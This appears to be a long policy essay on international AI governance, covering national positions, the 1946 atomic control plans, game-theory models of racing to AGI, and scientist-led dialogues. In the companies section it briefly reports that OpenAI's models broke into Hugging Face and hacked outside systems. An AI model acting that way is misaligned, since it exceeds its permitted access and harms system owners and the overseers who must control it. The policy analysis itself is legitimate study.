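China supports, at least in general terms, nearly everything the United States refuses. At the Security Council debate, its vice-minister for foreign affairs, Ma Zhaoxu, called for an international consensus on governing AI. Premier Li Qiang had already proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai to establish it, and its headquarters will probably be there.

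Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to deepen their cooperation on innovation. They present China as a partner that helps others build their own AI and narrow the "intelligence gap", in contrast to an exclusive club. This appeals to governments that fear dependence on American companies.

Experts at the July forum were less impressed. They noted that few of the signatories were high-level, that no Western countries had signed, and that few African ones had, even though the organisation is meant to serve the developing world. They thought it was more about appearances than clear commitments. In their view, China has done more to build other countries' capacity by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

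A promise to cooperate on innovation gives no state a reason to reveal a dangerous model or accept an inspector, so at present the new organisation matters more for influence than for catastrophic risk. A supporter could fairly answer that organisations often come before obligations, and that this one could grow in the same way as the IAEA. The IAEA opened in 1957, eleven years before countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required its inspections.

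It is uncertain how seriously Beijing takes that risk. The risk categories in the International AI Safety Report, the expert review that Yoshua Bengio chairs, have appeared in Chinese AI law. Some people at the July forum thought that Chinese policymakers would act on catastrophic risk only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, while others thought that recent American models and restrictions had already begun to change the policymakers' minds. In November Xi asked Trump to work with China on AI security risks and on keeping the technology under human control. A leader can make that request without committing to much, but it is a better starting point than denying the risk.

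The dispute over chips complicates any deal. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China and tightened the restrictions just before the November meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute remained unresolved. A cap on computing power at today's levels would leave China permanently behind, and Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that this was its purpose. They might be more open to a cap that held back the United States first or came with more access to chips, but American officials would resist both.

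China would gain standing from a joint body, particularly one that treated it as an equal of the United States. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official account of the November meeting, stresses "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Beijing would probably accept a UN scientific assessment, a bilateral channel and shared testing methods. A Chinese state research academy has already invited foreign organisations to pool their benchmarks. Beijing is much less likely to accept foreign inspectors in Chinese laboratories while the chip controls last. It is still conceivable, since China already lets international inspectors into its factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

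### Britain

Britain has a well-regarded testing institute but little power over the companies whose models it tests. An international agreement would make the institute more useful and give Britain more influence than its own AI industry could. In September 2026 Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

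The proposed agreement is the Manchester Compact, which Burnham hopes to conclude by the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office set out four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public hear about them.
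3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The American and Chinese governments could readily sign the first and fourth, since both leaders have endorsed human control in some form and both governments oppose bad actors. The second is harder because, under the White House accord, companies report problems to their own directors, and the American framework for reviewing models is secret. The third depends on who chooses the experts. An auditor hired by OpenAI would satisfy the accord and might satisfy a loosely worded compact, but would do little to reassure the Chinese government, and American officials would be just as doubtful of an auditor hired by a Chinese company.

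The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. The United States and Britain, then under an earlier prime minister, declined to sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025. The 2026 declaration in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk described as in line with the Trump administration's positions. So the United States and China might well sign a compact limited to principles and voluntary standards. Under its present policy, the United States would probably refuse to sign one that created a permanent body to check on developers, and China would then have less reason to accept scrutiny itself.

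Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British prime minister to chair the G20, who brought rich countries together on financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The comparison comes from a Politico analysis that the Greek news site Enikos relayed in *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026). The precedent is useful because Brown's 2009 London summit created the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's banks and reviews how members carry out agreed reforms. The board has no treaty and cannot compel anyone. An AI version would suit Britain very well, but it is the sort of institution that Washington asked the G20 not to create. Brown was also responding to a crisis that had already happened, and every country at the summit was losing money.

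The same analysis lists other obstacles, including warnings from technology companies, splits within the British government and a very tight timetable. *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026) adds that Burnham's plans could change quickly, judging by his first four months in office. Britain's first task is to win agreement on technical standards, and the AI Security Institute has promised to publish details before the G20 leaders meet in Miami this month. Standards are a sensible place to begin, because a government can adopt a test without admitting that it needs supervision. If one of the powers refuses, Britain could still form the kind of coalition that Chesterman and Hall propose.

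### European Union

The EU already has binding rules in its AI Act, so it needs an international body to write such rules less than others do. The Act lets the European Commission demand information from developers of the largest general-purpose models sold in Europe, evaluate those models and impose fines. At the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, the EU's representative, Roberto Viola, instead emphasised a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

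Both points serve European interests. If a European regulator restricts an American model on the evidence of its own experts, it can expect the US government to call the decision protectionist. The decision is easier to defend if scientists from every region have described the danger. And if other countries compete for investment by loosening their rules, European companies will ask why they face stricter ones. That pressure is already visible. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months, although its transparency rules took effect in August.

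Even with the Act in place, Europe depends on what other governments do about loss of control. The case for treating the Act as enough is that Europe is too large a market to abandon, so companies will follow its rules there and may find it simpler to work the same way everywhere. This argument works best for products. It is much weaker for models that a developer in California or Hangzhou keeps for its own research, which are the most likely to speed up AI research and may never come onto the European market. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes.

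The EU would probably support a scientific panel, common tests and incident reporting. It would resist any international standard that companies could use to argue for weakening the AI Act. It has also sided with the United States on chip supply by joining Pax Silica, which may make it a less convincing go-between with China.

### Developing countries

Before the Geneva meeting, the UN spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Capacity-building is the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions they need to use and govern a technology. Most other groups ranked safety first.

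The result covers all governments, but about two-thirds of UN members are developing countries, so their needs probably explain much of it. Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, told the Security Council in 2025 that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data, and that 38% of the continent has internet coverage, against a world average above 68%. A minister in that position is already losing out from having too little AI, while catastrophic risk is uncertain and comes from laboratories that the minister cannot influence. Researchers and campaigners who respond to a UN consultation about AI are more likely to focus on its harms in their work.

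These governments do care about danger. Somalia's president warned the Council of "digital colonialism", and Attaf said that Africa refused to become a "lab rat" for new technology. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, asked for a global framework to limit the harm that a few countries and companies could do with so much power. These are complaints about safety, but they focus on who would bear the risk and who would decide. A body of scientists from six rich countries that studied only extinction would not address either concern.

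A bargain like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty might join the two priorities. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls on others to help. In an AI version, rich states and companies would pay for computing time, training and access to models, and the recipients would accept safety rules and report incidents.

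It is fair to ask what the AI powers would get for their money, since most developing countries have no frontier laboratory to restrain. They could offer three things:

- **Incident reports.** Attackers may try an AI tool on a poorly defended bank or hospital before they use it on a strong one, so early reports from such places would help everyone.
- **No safe havens.** If the leading states ever limited training, developers might move their data centres to countries outside the agreement.
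- **Votes.** Developing countries have a majority in the General Assembly and can decide what a UN body studies and how much money it gets.

The bargain has a serious weakness because countries can get AI elsewhere without accepting safety rules in return. Anyone can download a capable Chinese model without promising anything. Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization both court countries with technology and investment, and neither is known for attaching strict safety conditions. Companies compete for the same countries. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic sit on a UN-backed commission, launched in July, that aims to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline, many of whom would be future customers.

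Some spending avoids this problem because it serves both priorities. A national team that can test whether a model gives sound medical advice in Swahili could learn to test whether it helps with pathogens. Engineers who can defend a power grid against AI-assisted attacks are useful whatever one expects from AI. A body that trained such people would give developing countries a reason to join even if they thought warnings of extinction were exaggerated. Training them would also cost far less than sharing large quantities of chips, and would spread fewer dangerous capabilities.

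### Companies

The companies have repeatedly asked for common rules. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). On 28 July, soon after OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed it.

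The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing all frontier AI development if that became necessary. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The main worry was recursive self-improvement. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories and said they wanted the ability to pause but did not want a pause itself.

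A company can consistently ask for rules while racing if it thinks that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. A rule that applies to all the companies removes that problem. Most people at these companies would give this explanation, and I see no need to treat it as a pretence.

Companies may also have self-interested reasons to call for rules. Large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones, and calling for future rules requires little of them now. Their investors also expect growth. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. OpenAI said it would delay its own share sale until it could make "confident safety decisions", while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Even a company that sincerely wants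 rules may behave badly before they exist. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

American antitrust law makes it risky for the companies to agree among themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by four rivals to delay their next models looks a lot like an agreement to hold back output. Arguing that the delay is for safety would be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

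Asking the government for a rule is much safer, because American courts generally protect rivals who lobby together. That may be one reason the July statement was a request to Washington. Under the White House accord, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. In those meetings, discussing how to test a model is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but agreeing on when to release one might. Trump's approval would not stop a customer from suing. A law or treaty that required the delay would largely solve the problem.

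Commercial secrecy is harder to overcome by law. To judge how fast AI is improving itself, an assessor needs to know how a company trains its models, how much compute it uses and how well its unreleased systems perform. The company needs to keep the same information from competitors, who would pay a great deal for it. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report are an example of this conflict. Experts at the July forum suggested separating what a company should publish from what it should show only to evaluators and public institutions. This could work inside one country, but an international body would have staff from rival countries. An executive order of June 2026 also set up a classified process for deciding which frontier models the US government covers. An American company might therefore not be free to share everything it knew with an international body, even if it wanted to.

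Companies' interests also differ. Nvidia signed the accord, but it makes its money selling chips, so it would lose more from a cap on computing power than from almost any rule about testing. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose less if the cap bound all their rivals. Most developers would probably accept auditors, common tests and confidential incident reports if their competitors had to accept them too. They would fight any arrangement that let a foreign official copy a model's weights.

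### Where interests meet and collide

| Issue | Overlap | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account of the evidence | The EU wants an independent baseline, Britain wants open information about risks, and China favours international consensus | The US government distrusts UN bodies, and companies hold much of the evidence |
| Human control | Trump and Xi both support it for military decisions, and it is Britain's first guardrail | Nobody has agreed how to check it |
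| Incident reports | Britain wants them quickly, and every developer could learn from its rivals' failures | Reports can expose trade secrets and security weaknesses |
| Outside checks on developers | Six American companies have accepted auditors, and EU law allows official evaluations | Companies choose their own auditors under the accord, and neither Washington nor Beijing has offered access to the other |
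| Limits on training | Many laboratory employees want the means to slow down together | The United States would give up part of a lead, China fears being frozen in second place, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips |
| Access to AI | Developing countries want it, and the United States, China and companies all want to supply it | The suppliers compete for influence, and wider access makes misuse easier |
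| A new permanent body | China has founded one, and Britain wants a stronger international framework | The United States has asked the G20 to create none, and the EU would oppose one that weakened its AI Act |

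## Working out when rival states can agree

The closest precedent for an agreement between AI rivals dates from 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and its officials seriously discussed giving them up. The United States and the Soviet Union both publicly endorsed international control, but the talks had failed by the end of the year.

### The atomic plans of 1946

An American committee under Dean Acheson, then under-secretary of state, asked five consultants how international control of atomic energy might work. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran a government power company, and they included Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. Their work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. According to the report,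 the consultants began by trying to design a system of inspection, but after seven weeks they agreed unanimously that inspection alone could not provide security.

Part of the trouble was technical, because making fuel for a power station and making explosive for a bomb involve mostly the same steps. A country could run a lawful plant for years, and its neighbours would have only its word that it would not go on to make bombs. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to understand it as well as the operators did. They thought the human problems were even worse. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and citizens would resent foreigners questioning them. A government that suspected its neighbour of secretly building bombs would also have a strong reason to cheat and build its own.

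The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium mines and the plants that could make nuclear explosives, and would license safer activities. Any national plant of the dangerous kind would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess what it was for. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would be warned and would have plants on their own soil.

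The report left open when the United States would stop making bombs. The consultants reasoned that the timetable might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked, so they left it to the negotiators. They also assured American readers that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still have its plants and so be in a favourable position. That advantage was a selling point in Washington but gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse the plan.

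In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman had appointed to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a harsher version. In *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch (1946) called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said that no country could use its Security Council veto to protect them. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place.

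*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written with AI in mind, describes this order as a hidden American veto. The first step was a survey of uranium supplies, including Soviet ones, which meant the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the plan, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its research, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. The problem predated Baruch, since the consultants had also put raw materials first.

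Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

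That autumn the UN commission's Scientific and Technical Committee reported that it saw no scientific reason to think effective control impossible, but explicitly left the political questions to others. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a refusal. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

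### Why the plan failed

Baruch got some of the blame even at the time. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought his fight over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, a veto in the UN could not stop the others from going to war. Soviet officials had more reason to care about the veto, because America's allies dominated the UN. One of their scientific advisers expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice. It was bad diplomacy for Baruch to make so much of the veto in public that he could hardly retreat. But if he had dropped his demand, the two sides would still have argued over who disarmed first.

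Another explanation is that neither government much wanted a deal. Historians generally think Stalin was fully committed to a Soviet bomb from August 1945. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or desirable. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the much larger Soviet army, and they were sure of their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American was like comparing an oxcart with a car. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* called the plan "an early, serious attempt" at control, while Zaidi and Dafoe note another view, that Baruch designed it as propaganda.

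Inspection also created a problem that no negotiator could have solved. Inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would have learned where the Soviet plants were, and American bombers could then have attacked them. Zaidi and Dafoe give this problem considerable weight, and conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail and that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Success would have required very different circumstances, such as military equality between the two powers. Their judgement is convincing about the American side, but they acknowledge that historians know much less about Soviet decisions.

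Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. If Stalin wanted a bomb because he expected the Americans to keep theirs, good evidence that they were disarming might have changed his mind, but no inspector could have done so if he wanted one whatever the Americans did.

### A two-state example

A small example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. Two states decide at the same time whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets 6 points. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 4. But if anyone races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. Multiplying the racing outcomes by the chance of avoiding catastrophe, 1 − *p*, gives each state's average result:

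| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 6 | 2(1 − *p*) |
| **Race** | 10(1 − *p*) | 4(1 − *p*) |

If the rival races, racing is always better, because 4(1 − *p*) is twice 2(1 − *p*). If the rival restrains, racing is better only when 10(1 − *p*) is more than 6, so when *p* is below 0.4. Below that point, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best to race whatever the other does, so both race and get at most 4, although each would get 6 if both restrained.

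Above 0.4, a state does best to hold back if its rival holds back, but still does best to race if its rival races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable. This is an assurance problem, in which each party would hold back if it were confident that the others would too.

How confident does it have to be? Suppose that *p* is 0.5 and that a state thinks its rival will race with probability *q*. Restraining gives it 6(1 − *q*) + 1*q*, or 6 − 5*q*, and racing gives it 5(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 5 − 3*q*. Restraint is better only if *q* is below one half. The same calculation for other values of *p* shows how much distrust restraint can survive:

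| Probability of catastrophe if anyone races | Restrain only if the chance that the rival races is below |
|---|---|
| 0.4 or less | No level is low enough |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 91% |

A scientific panel can change what governments believe about *p*. If it persuades two rivals that *p* is 0.6 when they had thought it was 0.3, mutual restraint becomes possible, and with stronger evidence of danger they can hold back even if they suspect each other more. But a panel that reviews research cannot tell either government whether the other has started a secret training run, so that assurance has to come from verification.

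Verification can help even governments that see no danger. Suppose inspectors might detect a cheat early enough for the rival to start racing and catch up. A cheat who is caught then gets 4(1 − *p*), as if both had raced from the start. With *p* at zero, cheating gives 10 points if undetected and 4 if caught, while keeping the agreement gives 6, so cheating is the worse choice once the chance of being caught exceeds two-thirds. With *p* at 0.2, a chance just over 40% is enough. Barnard and colleagues likewise wanted danger signals early enough for other nations to respond. For AI, this depends on how quickly a lead grows. If a few months of secret work let one side's AI improve itself beyond anyone's reach, catching the cheat afterwards would do little to help the rival.

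The example also assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If each racer separately had a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, a state facing a racer would get 2(1 − *p*) by holding back and 4(1 − *p*)² by joining in. Holding back would be better whenever *p* was above 0.5. It would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, so the assurance problem would exist only when *p* was between 0.4 and 0.5. States would therefore benefit from asking a study body how much danger the second-placed developer adds, as well as how dangerous the leader is.

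Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the common view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is always the better choice. They argue that supporters of racing overestimate its gains and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. In the two-state example, a state whose rival will copy its choice gets 6 points by restraining and at most 4 by racing, so it should restrain at any level of danger. This holds only if the rival sees the restraint and believes it will last.

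People seem to respond to their opponents in this way, at least in a laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants chose unsafe development more often after an opponent had done so and when they were behind, and that their general appetite for risk mattered less. The analyses were exploratory and the game was simplified, so the results are at best suggestive of how governments would behave.

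### When the two states disagree about the danger

Now suppose that the two states disagree about *p*. State A's government thinks it is 0.2, and state B's thinks it is 0.6. A expects 8 points from racing against a restrained rival and only 6 from restraint, so it will race whatever B does. B can work out that A will race, which leaves B expecting 1.6 points from racing and 0.8 from holding back. B therefore races too, even though it believes this brings a 60% chance of catastrophe, and it would still race if it were convinced that *p* was 0.9.

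The less worried government therefore decides the outcome for both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues similarly that even responsible developers will probably disagree about what is safe, and that the least cautious may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries working towards artificial general intelligence. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one will judge the danger small enough to race. If each of ten developers had an independent 10% chance of making that judgement, the chance that at least one would do so would be 65%.

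In the example, a study body achieves little by giving a more alarming report to governments that are already alarmed, but moving A from 0.2 to 0.5 makes an agreement possible. The body therefore needs to involve A's own scientists and answer the doubts A actually has. If A still disagrees, a penalty for racing worth more than 2 points, such as losing access to chips or foreign customers, would make restraint A's better choice even at 0.2.

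Governments can also be wrong about each other's beliefs. Both might think *p* is 0.6 while each supposes that the other thinks it is 0.2. Each then expects the other to race, so both race. A joint assessment that both publicly accepted could correct this mistake even if it contained no new science. But a government can easily endorse a report it does not believe. If it privately saw little danger, it would gain from its rival holding back, so it might endorse an alarming report and race anyway.

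### Experiments with a catastrophe threshold

A panel might also be asked where the danger begins. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested how much that knowledge matters. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in 40 groups of ten for an experiment about climate negotiations, but did not mention climate to the players.

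Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each, and contribute them to a common project. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell below a threshold, every member lost a much larger sum. Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, both non-binding. Then they all contributed at the same time.

The researchers ran four versions with ten groups each. The threshold was either 150 chips or an unknown number between 100 and 200, and the loss was either €15 or an unknown amount between €10 and €20. A computerised spinning wheel chose the unknown values after everyone had contributed.

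| Threshold | Loss | Average contribution by a group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 150.9 chips | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 155.5 chips | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77.2 chips | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 79.9 chips | 0 of 10 |

Not knowing the size of the loss did no harm, but all 20 groups failed when they didn't know the threshold. Sixteen of them contributed too little to have any chance, and the other four had at best a 20% chance and lost when the wheel was spun. Players in these groups proposed higher targets than players who knew the threshold, but most then gave less than they had pledged. When the threshold was known, 98% of players gave at least what they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed, one player had broken a pledge.

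The incentives explain most of this, because uncertainty about the threshold turns an assurance problem back into a prisoner's dilemma. When the threshold is 150 and everyone else gives 15 chips, a player who gives none saves €6 but causes a €15 loss. When the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more expensive chip within that range lowers the risk by only one percentage point. The buyer pays €1 for a chip worth about €0.20 to them and €2 to the group.

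Narrowing the range helps only when it becomes very small. Barrett and Dannenberg tested smaller ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided catastrophe with a range of 140 to 160, but four in ten did with 145 to 155, as Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) report in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

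Hurlstone and colleagues ran their own version with 240 people in groups of six, who contributed over ten rounds. A quarter of the groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the latter groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range reliably raised contributions. Measured against a threshold of $120, 70% of the groups given the narrower range would have succeeded, compared with 30% of those given only the original range. With only ten groups in each condition, that difference in success rates could have been due to chance.

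### How far the experiments carry over to AI

The finding about thresholds looks bad for the prospects of agreement on AI. Nobody can say at what level of capability people would lose control of a system, or whether there is a single level. Proposed compute limits differ by a factor of up to ten thousand, far more than any range in the experiments. Developers also approach the danger in steps, each of which may look acceptable. In the two-state example, a 20% risk of catastrophe is well below the point where restraint becomes attractive, but five steps that each carry that risk have a combined risk of 67%.

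The more hopeful finding, that people cooperate without knowing how bad the catastrophe will be, applies poorly to AI. The players knew they would lose at least €10, whereas governments disagree about whether advanced AI would cause a catastrophe at all, a kind of doubt the experiment did not test. AI also differs from climate in who can cause the harm. In the experiment, the outcome depended on the group's total, so generous players could sometimes make up for a careless one. With AI, a single laboratory might lose control of a system however careful the others had been.

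Students playing once for a few euros are also an imperfect guide to states, which deal with each other for decades and can punish broken promises. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend using that power. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty, so joining was worthwhile as long as others joined. An AI treaty could similarly restrict outsiders' access to chips or models. Its compute limit would be a political choice rather than a fact about nature, but states would know the penalty for crossing it. Merely announcing a limit would probably achieve much less, since the players who didn't know the threshold also proposed targets and then ignored them.

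### When more information makes a race more dangerous

The argument so far favours giving rivals more information. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of an AI race in which it can do harm. The model works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum called μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety.
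3. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise disaster strikes everyone.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others will do.

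For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the model's formulas give a zero probability of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The probability is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to have a chance of winning. When both capabilities are public, the leader bases its level of safety on the size of its lead, so the information is dangerous if it reveals a close race. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader chooses complete safety, but with a lead of 0.1 it keeps only a tenth of full safety, and the probability of disaster is 90%.

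The ranking can change when enmity is low and capability matters less than risk-taking. With *e* and μ both at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 78% if the two teams know only their own capabilities and 67% if everything is public. Complete ignorance is still safest in the model, but it is hardly possible for companies that test their own AI models and publish the scores. Armstrong and colleagues justified assuming ignorance in 2013 by arguing that nobody knew how hard AI was to build, so teams could not tell how close they were.

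The model also leaves out the new information about danger and the checks on compliance that an international body might provide. Every team in it already knows exactly how much danger each cut in safety brings, so a panel could tell them nothing new. The teams also cannot make an agreement, so inspectors would have nothing to check. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could let teams escape the dangerous result, and they warn that secrecy can hinder the trust this would need. Their result is therefore a reason to be careful with information about who is ahead, but a much weaker reason to hide evidence about danger or compliance.

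The atomic history gives the worry some support. In the late 1940s, American officials badly underestimated Soviet progress, while several generals and commentators called for a preventive attack. Zaidi and Dafoe think credible news of the Soviet programme could have led to war. The same news might also have made Washington take international control more seriously, since officials felt little need for it partly because they were confident of a long American lead.

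An AI body could try to verify that states are complying with an agreement without revealing how capable their models are. Inspectors might, for example, confirm only that no training run had exceeded an agreed limit. This is harder for safety testers, because testing whether a model can hack a power grid also reveals how advanced its developer's AI is.

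## Opening talks between governments and between scientists

Talking is the easiest way for rivals to correct mistaken beliefs about each other, and it can start long before there is a treaty to negotiate. Scientists and retired officials often go first because they can try out an idea without being committed to it, as a serving minister would be.

### How unofficial dialogue works

Diplomats call these talks "Track 2" and official negotiations "Track 1". An institute or foundation that both sides trust invites a few dozen people. The most useful guests know the subject and have influence with their governments, such as heads of laboratories, former ministers and professors who advise officials. Serving officials sometimes attend, but speak only for themselves. Choosing guests is difficult because people close to a government can take ideas back to it but are less free to disagree with it,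 while independent critics may have no one in government to pass ideas to.

Many meetings use the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else was there. A Chinese professor can then question a Chinese policy without being named in the press. The July 2026 forum that Tanner and colleagues summarised followed the rule, so their account gives the experts' opinions without attributing them. This makes it impossible for outsiders to judge how much weight an opinion deserves.

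If the group wants a joint statement, the organisers usually write a draft and the participants argue over it for a day or two. Participants sign as individuals and anyone who objects can decline, so the statement can be bolder than one that needs every government's consent. The text also has to mean the same thing in each language. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a sentence about keeping AI under control can sound to a Chinese official like one about protecting the state.

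Participants then take the statement to ministers and advisers, sometimes the next morning. Any effect is hard to trace, because officials who adopt an idea seldom credit the person who suggested it.

### Pugwash and the nuclear treaties

The usual model for talks between scientists is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others called on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Two years later 22 scientists from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They attended as private individuals and met off the record, though the Soviet scientists needed their government's approval to come. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American bomb project, ran the organisation for its first 16 years.

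Supporters credit Pugwash with helping to bring about two treaties. The evidence is better for the treaty that came later.

In the early 1960s the great powers were trying to ban nuclear tests, but disagreed about how to detect explosions underground. At a Pugwash conference in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes", which would need few foreign visitors. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea and offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The Americans wanted more inspections, and the two sides did not agree. The treaty of 1963 banned all tests except those underground. Each side could detect the banned tests from outside the other's territory, so the treaty did not need the black boxes. Public anger about fallout and fear after the Cuban missile crisis probably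 did more to bring it about than the scientists' proposal did.

The 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles is a stronger case. At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the Americans Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that such defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. Their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced, and as late as 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defence was moral. Scientists kept arguing the point at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American group, and Soviet policy then changed. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives these contacts substantial credit for the change. But by then the Soviet leaders also had a disappointing defence system around Moscow and a new American one to worry about, and either could have changed their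 minds without the scientists.

Evangelista also found that Soviet centralisation gave outsiders few ways to reach the leadership but allowed a leader who accepted an idea to carry it out. In the United States, outsiders can get their ideas heard more easily, but those ideas then have to survive Congress, rival agencies and the next election. Centralisation probably has the same effects on AI talks with China.

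### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The closest equivalent for AI is a series of meetings that began in October 2023, convened by Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI labs, supports the series.

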